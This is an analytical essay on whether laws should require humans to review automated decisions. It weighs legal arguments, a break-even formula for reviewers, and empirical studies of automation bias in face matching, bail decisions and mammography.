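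An official's signature doesn't guarantee that explanation. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post by the legal scholar Frank Pasquale on the AUSPUBLAW blog, discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. At least one human referee reviews each draft, signing it if they agree and revising it if they don't. The department investigates any discrepancy. Every ruling has a human name on it, but agreeing is less trouble than disagreeing, and five minutes is not long to compare a draft with a hearing transcript. Pasquale argues that in many cases human reasoners should articulate the reasons themselves, in response to the arguments put to them.

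The last reason for requiring a human is that a person can fit a judgment to the individual case. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher whose student keeps doing badly in exams. The teacher talks to the student, learns that he or she is caring for younger siblings, and extends a deadline. Software that had only the marks could not have done this.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. A model trained on past cases generalises from them and will normally treat two students alike if their recorded details match, whereas a teacher can ask about something nobody thought to record.

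Binns acknowledges that individual justice can conflict with consistency, since two students with the same marks may get different deadlines, and that it can create new inequalities if only some people get a reviewer's careful attention.

In criminal justice, some objections to algorithmic risk scores apply even when a human reviews them. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, notes that parental neglect, domestic violence or the criminality of relatives can raise an offender's risk score, so algorithms may treat people as predestined to commit crime. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, argues that even fairer and more accurate tools would still infringe the right to be treated as an individual. If they are right, a judge's approval doesn't solve the problem, because the judge still relies on the same generalisation.

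### Huq's case against a general right

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes that none of these reasons justifies a general right to a human decision when the state grants benefits or uses coercion. But he considers machines suitable only where the state makes many similar decisions and has enough past data to predict from, and he excludes decisions with an ethical component.

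On accuracy, Huq argues that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do, and that a human reviewer may add more errors than she removes. He calls this "undue process", a safeguard that leaves the people it should protect worse off. His main example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the guidelines no longer bound judges, the differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some jurisdictions. This is suggestive, but a difference between sentences is not necessarily an error, and Huq accepts that judging whether a disparity is unwarranted requires a view of why we punish.

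His answer to the Catherine Taylor case has three parts:

- People whose refusals were correct will appeal too. Huq calls them the Elizabeth Taylors, and a reviewer can't easily tell them from the Catherines. Wealth or education may predict who appeals better than the merits of the case do, and an undeserving winner may take a benefit from somebody in need.
- Many legal rules list in advance the facts that count, so a new reason makes no difference.
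- If the data are poor, it is better to repair them for everybody than to correct one case at a time.

The first part is a real drawback of appeals. The second doesn't answer Taylor's complaint, because she needed officials to correct false information, not to consider a new kind of fact. Repairing the database would help later applicants, but she would get the housing assistance only if somebody also reopened her case. Huq replies that an error is not by itself a wrong, since criminal courts also accept some risk of convicting the innocent. But criminal courts let convicted people appeal.

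Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to control of whole systems. They classify ways of contesting a decision by whether the law uses precise rules or open standards, and by whether it emphasises procedure or gives people substantive rights. For a housing claim, a precise procedural rule might allow 30 days to object, while an open standard might promise a fair opportunity to do so. A precise substantive rule might oblige the council to use the claimant's latest payslip, while an open standard might require a reasonable decision. The distinction between procedure and substance matters because a claimant with only procedural rights could be heard properly and still get the same wrong decision.

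A right to contest decisions is a much better argument for human review on appeal than for human approval of every decision. Even an appeal may not always require a human. If the only mistake is an outdated salary figure, software could accept a current payslip and recalculate.

Huq also doubts that a human process is more dignified. A welfare applicant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her, whereas a machine doesn't judge her in that way. She may hope that a person will show mercy, but Huq adds that nobody has a right to it. Which process is more dignified is partly an empirical question, and people probably differ on it. Letting applicants choose would therefore suit them better than requiring a human for everyone. The British rules on automated decisions partly do this by providing human intervention on request.

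Huq takes the demand for individual treatment more seriously. Suppose his laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. From another room, he believes it is blue now because of those odds. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend's belief would have been different, but Huq's would not. The law has reason to require evidence like the friend's before punishing someone for a past act, because a penalty deters people only if it depends on what they do. Huq accepts this but replies that most government algorithms make predictions, and that a machine can use individual evidence while a human can rely on statistics.

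This reply weakens the link between individual evidence and human decision-makers, but it does not refute Binns's argument. Binns asks whether somebody can depart from the general pattern when a case calls for it, and having more data about each person does not answer that question. But a reviewer who has five minutes to check a finished draft is unlikely to make such an exception. Individual justice is therefore a much stronger reason to have people make certain decisions, with adequate time, than to have them approve every output.

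Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises this as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) examines reasons for the European right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Adam-Prassl still wants the law to foster human agency, through mechanisms that go beyond humans in the loop.

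### A coin toss, a perfect judge and a spam filter

An official appointed to approve each decision of a council's benefits software could decide by tossing a coin, approving on heads and reversing on tails. If the software gets 10 claims in every 100 wrong, she would on average correct five of them and reverse 45 correct decisions, leaving 50 wrong. She would still be a human in the loop with full authority, and an inspector who took frequent overrides as a sign of independence would judge her favourably.

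She doesn't serve the other values either, because she has not listened to the claimant, considered the case or formed a reason she could give. She only gives the claimant someone to name in a complaint, which has some value because the council can dismiss her and her successor may read the files. But a claimant gets a hearing or an individual judgment only if the reviewer listens and considers the case, so a law that requires only her presence secures neither.

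A machine judge might decide housing appeals more accurately than any human, yet be unable to hear a plea. Such accuracy is no longer far-fetched. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger had been severely injured in a car accident, and the judge had to choose between Kansas law, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which has no cap. In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the place of the accident. In others it sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived.

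GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Posner and Saran caution that a judge who departs from the expected answer under the looser standard may be using discretion the law allows, and that some departures may be attempts to do justice. But the experiment also varied which party was more sympathetic, and this did not sway the judges.

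What a human would add to the machine judge depends on what the claimant needs. If she says that her income figure is out of date, a clerk with no power over the outcome could correct it and run the machine again. If she missed a deadline because her son was in hospital, and the rules allow no exceptions, she needs somebody with the authority to make one. That person will also make exceptions for some people who merely tell a good story. If she just wants a person to listen, she may feel insulted by a listener who can't change anything.

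Suppose the machine alone gets 2 appeals in 100 wrong, and adding a human with power to grant exceptions raises this to 4. Anyone who prefers the human has to justify that choice to the two extra people who wrongly lose. Solove and Matsumi (2023) would object to settling the matter by counting errors, because they hold in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. If the right outcome depends partly on compassion, a machine that leaves compassion out may not have been the more accurate judge. This defence works for decisions where compassion is relevant, such as eviction, but hardly for checking whether an income is below a fixed limit.

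An official reviewer of a spam filter's decisions would have to read other people's private mail. The recipient can check the filter better, because she knows whether she was expecting an invoice and can retrieve it from the junk folder. Software that hides an advertisement for watches raises no serious question of dignity.

Senders may still have reason to contest a filter's decisions. If a large email provider's filter hides every invoice from a small plumbing firm, the firm loses money without knowing why, and its customers don't know to look for the invoices. An employee who handles complaints and can correct the filter would help, but having someone approve each message would be the wrong form of oversight.

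### The case for a single rule

These examples support different human roles for different uses, but a legislator might still prefer one rule because it is simpler. A company with 30 AI tools would not have to pay lawyers to classify each one, members of the public would know that a person checks every decision, and an inspector could ask the same question everywhere. The rule would also cover uses that nobody had thought of when the legislature passed it.

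Companies can also game the categories. A company can add a token reviewer so that a decision is not "solely" automated, or argue in California that it relied on a score heavily but not "primarily". A uniform requirement removes these particular loopholes.

Another argument is equality. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for an exception that gives elites human attention while others get automated treatment, with case studies that include content moderation and legal services. If the law left human review to the market, wealthy customers might buy it and everyone else might go without. A uniform rule would at least entitle everyone to review, although this would do little for people whose reviewers had no time.

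The main objection is that the rule can't be both simple and effective. Huq uses driving to distinguish a rule from a standard. A limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive reasonably is a standard. "A person must approve every decision" is like the speed limit, since an inspector only has to look for signatures. But the official with the coin complies with it. To exclude her, legislators have to require "meaningful" review, and then the inspector must decide how much time, information and authority are enough for a spam filter, a shortlist of job applicants or a medical scan. That requires the classification by use that the uniform rule was supposed to avoid.

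Companies can game the word "meaningful" too, by arguing that 40 seconds of review is enough instead of arguing that their software isn't high-risk. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that Article 22 of the GDPR came with no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review. Colorado's definition is more specific, but it leaves open how long a reviewer needs for each kind of decision.

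A vaguely worded rule can still work. Courts apply the duty of reasonable care to both surgeons and lorry drivers, and over many cases they work out what it means for each. Courts and regulators could do the same for meaningful review. But the duties for different uses of AI would end up with almost nothing in common except the name, and companies would spend some years guessing what theirs required before that was settled.

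## When adding a reviewer lowers expected harm: a worked calculation

Whether a reviewer reduces harm depends on how many errors she corrects, how many correct outputs she spoils, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and what her time costs. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay a housing claim, a single inequality relates these quantities. It uses six symbols:

- *e* is the system's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them.
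- *d* is the detection rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and corrects.
- *f* is the rate of wrong overrides, the share of correct outputs that she replaces with wrong ones.
- *M* is the harm done by an error that nobody corrects.
- *W* is the harm done by a wrong override.
- *c* is the cost of reviewing one case, in the same units as the harms.

Without a reviewer, the average harm per case is *eM*. With one, the errors she misses still do *e*(1 − *d*)*M* of harm, her wrong overrides add (1 − *e*)*fW*, and the review costs *c*. Review therefore pays when

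*e* × *d* × *M* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *W* + *c*

The left side is the harm she prevents. The right side is the harm she causes plus the cost of her time.

To use the formula, a deployer has to record wrong overrides as well as corrections, because a count of corrections alone won't reveal the harm reviewers do. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, asks evaluators of software that reads invoices and bank statements to distinguish four results of a review: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, needlessly changes a correct output, or passes an ambiguous case to someone else.

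### One reviewer, four systems

Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors (*d* = 50%) and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct outputs (*f* = 2%). Assume for now that a missed error and a wrong override are equally harmful and that her time is free. The table shows what happens when she reviews 10,000 decisions from each of four systems.

| System's error rate | Wrong decisions without her | Errors she misses | Wrong overrides | Wrong decisions with her |
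|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 198 | 248 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5 | 200 | 205 |

The reviewer cuts the total error rate from 10% to 6.8% on the least accurate system but raises it from 1% to 2.48% on the third. If both kinds of error do equal harm and review costs nothing, the break-even error rate is *f*/(*d* + *f*), here 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%. For the official who decided by tossing a coin, *d* and *f* were both 50%, so that official would help only if the software was wrong more than half the time.

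The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but the mix of correct and incorrect outputs she checks changes. When a developer reduces a system's error rate from 10% to 1%, the errors she could catch fall from 1,000 to 100, while the correct outputs she could spoil rise from 9,000 to 9,900. Her work could therefore help a council in the first year of a new benefits system but do more harm than good three years later, after the developer has fixed the common faults.

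At the extreme, a system makes no errors, so every override is wrong. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. They showed people pairs of photographs with a face-recognition system's verdict on whether both showed the same person. The system was right about every pair, and the researchers told participants that its accuracy on earlier pairs was over 99.9%. Participants still overruled it frequently, and none of the 110 matched its perfect score.

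If the reviewer decides each case afresh, we can replace the formula with a simpler test of whether she is more accurate than the system. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that handing a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if she is right more often on those cases than the model is. They tested this on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River in the north-western United States will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They calculated that the reviewer would break even with the model at an accuracy of about 93%, and the measured break-even point fell between 90% and 95%.

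A reviewer who only corrects the system's output can manage with less skill, as long as she leaves most of its correct decisions alone.

### Unequal harms and the cost of checking

With a system that is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer in the table prevents 50 errors and causes 198. Review still lowers expected harm if an uncorrected error does at least about four times as much harm as a wrong override. At an error rate of 0.1%, it must do at least about 40 times as much. A missed tumour may well be 40 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan. When two similar candidates compete for one job interview, there is no obvious reason why the software's mistake would be even four times as bad as the recruiter's.

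The harms of an uncorrected error and a wrong override can also depend on the software's output. If the software wrongly marks a scan as clear, the uncorrected error is a missed tumour, while wrongly overriding a correct "clear" only causes an unnecessary follow-up. These harms are reversed when the software reports a tumour. The same reviewer could therefore reduce expected harm by checking the scans marked clear and increase it by checking the others.

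Yu and colleagues assign a loss of 100 units to missing a dangerously warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. With a perfect reviewer, checking a "safe" prediction is worthwhile if the chance of error exceeds 1%, but checking a "dangerous" one is worthwhile only if it exceeds 33%. They chose these values for illustration rather than measuring them, but a rule that requires the same check for both predictions would waste effort under any similarly lopsided losses.

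If the reviewer's time costs *c* per review, the break-even error rate rises to (*fW* + *c*)/(*dM* + *fW*). Suppose either kind of mistake in a housing claim does £300 of harm and a review costs £5. The break-even rate for the reviewer in the table then rises from 3.8% to about 7.1%.

Even a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and introduces none, is worth paying for only if *eM* is greater than *c*. This condition alone rules out review for some uses. If a spam filter wrongly hides one message in 100 and each hidden message does £1 of harm, checking a message must cost less than a penny to be worthwhile.

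*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to an AI model that checks drafts written by AI. Looking up one fact took 3 minutes, and a missed error wasted 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. A single lookup caught 32% of the errors that the experimenters had planted. By the same formula, a one-lookup check saves time when more than about 1.6% of drafts contain an error, so it can be worthwhile at error rates too low to justify a full check.

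### Two reviewers for a face match

Under the AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification, either reviewer can block a match. Suppose each reviewer misses half of the false matches, which is realistic when mismatches are rare. In an experiment cited by Mueller and colleagues, people missed nearly 50% of mismatched faces when only 10% of pairs were mismatched.

If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, half of the false matches get past the first and half of those get past the second, so a quarter pass. If both reviewers miss the same false matches, half pass and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that passes is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*), where *m* is each reviewer's miss rate and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their mistakes. With a correlation of 0.4, for example, 35% pass.

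A second reviewer also blocks more true matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them, 81% pass both reviews and the system loses 19%.

Each reviewer has to meet the break-even condition separately. Take 10,000 matches, of which 100 are false. One reviewer stops 50 false matches and rejects 990 true ones, which is worthwhile if acting on a false match is at least about 20 times as harmful as rejecting a true one. A second, independent reviewer stops another 25 false matches and rejects another 891 true ones, so adding her is worthwhile only if acting on a false match is at least about 36 times as harmful. The second reviewer is easy to justify if police would arrest people based on a match and a rejection only leads to a fingerprint check, but she may be hard to justify if a rejection lets a dangerous suspect go free.

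*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) provides real data for this calculation. In the study, 801 untrained volunteers judged pairs of faces, including pairs that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. At the strictest security setting tested, the volunteers missed 21% of the false matches and accepted only 67% of the true ones. If two such reviewers erred independently and both had to accept a match, they would let through about 4% of false matches but reject 55% of true ones. Reviewers should reject fewer true matches in ordinary use, because the researchers had picked the true pairs that the algorithms scored as least alike. Three-quarters of the pairs also showed different people, which may have made volunteers readier to answer "different".

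Whether two reviewers make independent mistakes depends on how the deployer organises them. Recital 73 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to come from the same organisation and one to be the person operating the system. Two colleagues with the same training, looking at the same poor photograph, will probably make many of the same mistakes. If their answers were identical, combining them would bring no gain. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, found that combining several people's judgments of a face pair improved accuracy more than combining repeated judgments from one person.

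People also share biases that come from the task. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from students who had sorted pictures of blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed more than a single student did. Majority voting increases errors when the typical voter is wrong. The AI Act's rule avoids this problem because one sceptical reviewer is enough to stop a match.

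Another option is to let the reviewers discuss the case. In *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, Dowsett and Burton (2015) found that pairs who discussed the photographs beat people working alone, generally because they adopted the better partner's answer. On a harder set of faces, pairs scored 86.67%, compared with the 80.56% that the better partner had scored alone. But the AI Act requires separate verification, so a deployer that relies on discussion may not comply.

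### Three comparisons

The inequality compares a system working alone with the same system plus a reviewer. A mandate can create other comparisons too, depending on what the deployer would have done without it:

- Comparing AI alone with AI plus a reviewer shows whether adding a person improves an automated process. It matters if the deployer would otherwise have let the system decide.
- Comparing a human alone with a human using AI shows whether the software helps staff who would make the decisions anyway. If they do better with it, researchers call the gain augmentation. If the combination beats both the human alone and the AI alone, they call it synergy.
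- Comparing use with no use shows whether people are better off with the system, including whatever oversight the law demands, than with what would replace it. It matters if the requirement decides whether anyone deploys the system at all.

Even within one experiment, combining people with a system can look better or worse depending on whether the comparison is with the people alone or the system alone. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to judge pairs of faces, then showed them the verdict of a simulated recognition system and let them change their answers. People alone were right 65.3% of the time, people with the system 78.9%, and the system alone 92.3%. People with the system were therefore 13.6 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but 13.4 points less accurate than the system alone.

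To end up at 78.9%, the participants must also have wrongly overridden at least 14.5% of the system's correct verdicts, even if they corrected none of its errors. Those overrides outnumber the system's own errors, so catching every error would not have made up for them. The participants were untrained, though, and saw each pair of faces for ten seconds or less.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found the reverse. Judges there decide whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or require cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave the judges a risk-scoring tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. But following the tool alone would have produced significantly more errors than the judges made in predicting who would miss a court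 date or commit a new violent crime, mostly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people.

Neither experiment compares using AI with not using it, and that comparison can reverse the conclusion again. Suppose a clinic screens for an eye disease with software that finds 90% of cases. A specialist's review would raise this to 95%, but the clinic can afford reviews for only a third of its patients. Out of 900 people with the disease, the software alone would find 810. If the law forbids screening without review, the clinic will find 285, and if it gives up the software altogether, it may find hardly any. Researchers who compared only reviewed with unreviewed scans would still have recommended the mandate, because review raises the detection rate among the patients who are screened.

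### What the formula leaves out

The calculation treats *d* and *f* as fixed traits of the reviewer, but they depend on each other. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which describes how people separate a faint signal from noise. In the theory's standard form, the reviewer overrides an output when her suspicion of it passes a threshold. Correct outputs look less suspicious on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. If she lowers her threshold to catch more errors, she also rejects more correct outputs.

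If suspicion follows a bell curve in each group, as is usually assumed, the reviewer in the table would have to wrongly override about 6.3% of correct decisions to catch 70% of errors. On the system with a 10% error rate, that would leave about 870 wrong decisions per 10,000 instead of 680, so telling her to be more sceptical would make the results worse.

The same theory offers the best defence of reviewing accurate systems. A reviewer who knew that only 1% of outputs were wrong could raise her threshold for overriding them. With the ideal threshold, she would catch about 11 of the 100 errors and wrongly override about 5 correct outputs, leaving 94 wrong decisions. Her review would no longer do harm, but she would have to read 10,000 files to prevent a net six errors.

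Reviewers' performance also changes with the system. Edakoth and colleagues found that the volunteers missed 8.5% of false matches at the loosest setting they tested and 21% at the strictest. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches, but those that remain show people who look very much alike. A reviewer's effort can change too. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and switched between the two close to the error rate at which a full check became worthwhile. Workload also matters, since a person with 400 files a day can't study each one as closely as a person with 40. A deployer therefore needs to measure *d* and *f* under its staff's working conditions, and again after each major update.

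A small *e* is hard to measure. If an auditor checks 100 outputs and finds no errors, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lonkar states as a formal result that zero observed errors never imply zero risk. An average error rate also hides differences between cases. A system with a 1% error rate overall may be wrong a fifth of the time on claims from people who have just changed jobs, and reviewing only those claims could lower expected harm even when reviewing all claims does not. *M* also varies from person to person, since a wrongly refused claim may mean a week's delay for one tenant and eviction for another.

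In some uses, nobody can observe whether a decision was right. If a judge sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, no one learns whether he would have returned to court. Because judges were shown the recommendation at random, Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate the difference in error rates between judges with and without the tool, but not how often either group was wrong.

In others, people disagree about what the right decision is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring, and asks whether an employer's overseer has to accept the provider's interpretation of it. Suppose the provider considers a shortlist fair if it ignores sex, while the overseer wants women to make up the same share of the shortlist as of the applicants. When she moves a woman onto the list, she corrects an error by her own standard but makes a wrong override by the provider's.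 The formula cannot show whether she has helped until someone with the authority to choose a standard does so.

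## Whether reviewers notice the system's mistakes

People who check an AI system's output catch some of its errors, but often fewer than they would have avoided by working without it. In various studies, doctors reading scans caught between about a fifth and two-thirds of the system's errors. In two of those studies, doctors missed errors on scans they had judged correctly on their own, so they did not always notice errors they were able to recognise.

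### Results from 106 experiments

Few researchers report a detection rate. Most compare the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023.

Some experiments counted correct answers and others rated quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average, and corrects slightly for small samples. If people score 70% on average with AI and 65% without it, and the standard deviation is 10 points, *g* is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

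In the table, a positive number means that people with AI did better than the comparison in the first column.

| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI alone, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

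On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but the combination did not beat whichever of the two was better alone. The bottom row matters most for a human-oversight requirement because it covers cases where the AI was better than the people. In those cases, adding a person made the results worse than leaving the AI alone, by about half a standard deviation. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to the role of a human in the loop.

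Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one research team, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

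These figures put limits on the detection rate. The AI got 27% of the bird pictures wrong, and people working with it got only 10% wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, people may have corrected some errors, but they changed more correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, a reviewer's detection rate depends on her skill at the task, and a law that requires human oversight of every use of AI will get very different results from one use to the next.

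The AI systems in these experiments are old. AI now beats people at many more tasks, so more of today's uses would fall in the group where adding a person made things worse. But the average is a poor guide to any one workplace, because 97.7% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and the researchers chose tasks that suit a laboratory.

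People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose among fixed options (−0.27), and slightly better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. An editor who rewrites an AI's draft may therefore add more than an official who approves or rejects its decisions.

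### Feedback and missing information

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that these averages underestimate people because most of the experiments gave them no chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants had a single session with no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 papers included a condition in which participants were told the correct answer after each case.

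Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations, synergy was +0.30 when there was feedback and −0.31 when there was none. One plausible reason is that an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and people need to see some convincing explanations turn out to be wrong before they learn which ones to doubt.

The evidence for the positive figure is weak, since it comes from 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. The negative figure comes from 148 results, and its interval excludes zero. No study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the papers with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

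It is also unclear what people learn from feedback. In three studies that shared data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to side with an AI that was better than they were, as long as the task gave them useful signals. This raises their accuracy but doesn't necessarily help them notice errors. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 92% of the time will also be right 92% of the time, but will catch none of the system's mistakes.

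Many reviewers in real jobs, such as benefits officials and recruiters, get little feedback unless their employer mixes in cases with known answers. The experiments without feedback may therefore reflect ordinary review fairly well, even if they are weak evidence of what people could achieve.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can call a decision biased only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. They examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that reported flaws in how people decided, and only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

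An earlier version of *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) describes a hypothetical experiment in which participants decide whether to book a flight with help from an AI that predicts delays. The researchers tell participants that the AI is right 80% of the time and show them its confidence score, but they describe the score ambiguously and don't say how often flights run late. Even a perfectly rational participant couldn't calculate the chance of a delay from this information. If participants then follow more of the AI's wrong predictions when they see explanations, the researchers may report reasonable guesses as over-reliance.

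Hullman and colleagues also object to judging a decision by its outcome. Taking an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain is sensible, even if the day stays dry. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who knows that 1 output in 100 is wrong but cannot tell which. If accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a correct one, she should accept all 100. She would then detect none of the system's mistakes, but she would not have shown any bias.

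A wrong decision affects the person who receives it in the same way whether the reviewer was biased or badly informed, so the objection does little to support the claim that reviewers notice errors. It does affect the remedy, because training reviewers to resist automation bias won't help those who lack the information to spot the mistake.

### Automation bias, vigilance and anchoring

The concept of automation bias first appeared in aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a council official might pay a fraudulent housing claim because the software didn't mark it as suspicious. In an error of commission, a person acts on a false alarm or bad advice, as the official would if she refused an honest claim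 because the software marked it.

Even when an official has the power to override the software, its omissions are harder to catch than claims it marks wrongly. A marked claim gives her something specific to check, but to find an omission she has to search the whole file herself, which is the work the council bought the software to avoid.

Vigilance decline is the loss of attention during a long watch for something that rarely happens. A related problem is that people searching images are more likely to miss a target when targets are rarer, as Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out. He estimates that about 0.4% of people in a North American screening population have disease. If software took half of the scans away from radiologists, the share among the remaining scans would still be only about 0.8%.

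A good AI system's errors are also rare targets. An official who reviews 400 claims a day will have four errors a day to catch if the software is wrong 1% of the time, but only two a week if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. If she behaves like the participants in studies such as Wolfe's, she will miss a larger share of the errors as the software improves. A break-even calculation that keeps the detection rate constant while the error rate falls would then overestimate the share of errors that reviewers of very accurate systems catch.

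Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees on their own judgment. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues observed it in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) when they showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Participants favoured the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was right.

Any of these tendencies could grow or fade over months of use. A doctor might come to accept an AI's advice without looking, start ignoring its warnings because so many are false (alert fatigue), or learn when it is reliable. Most trials can't distinguish these possibilities. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose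 measuring a "habituation effect" by comparing people who have had the tool for every case so far with people who are seeing it for the first time. An agency that relies on a one-day test of its reviewers assumes that this effect is small.

### Mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

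Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the supposed AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so even the most experienced group missed more than half of the errors.

The study used no real AI system, so it measures how doctors respond to advice they think comes from one. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the study's figures directly to practice for that reason. The study also compares images with right and wrong suggestions rather than readings with and without AI, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have rated correctly alone.

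In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI product with 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with it. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% alone but only 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that the readers also fixed their gaze on the images of those cancers slightly less often when they had the AI.

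These were errors of omission, and false alarms had no such effect. On healthy scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one healthy scan with three false prompts. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. The prompts had scores of 35% or less, so they may have reassured the readers.

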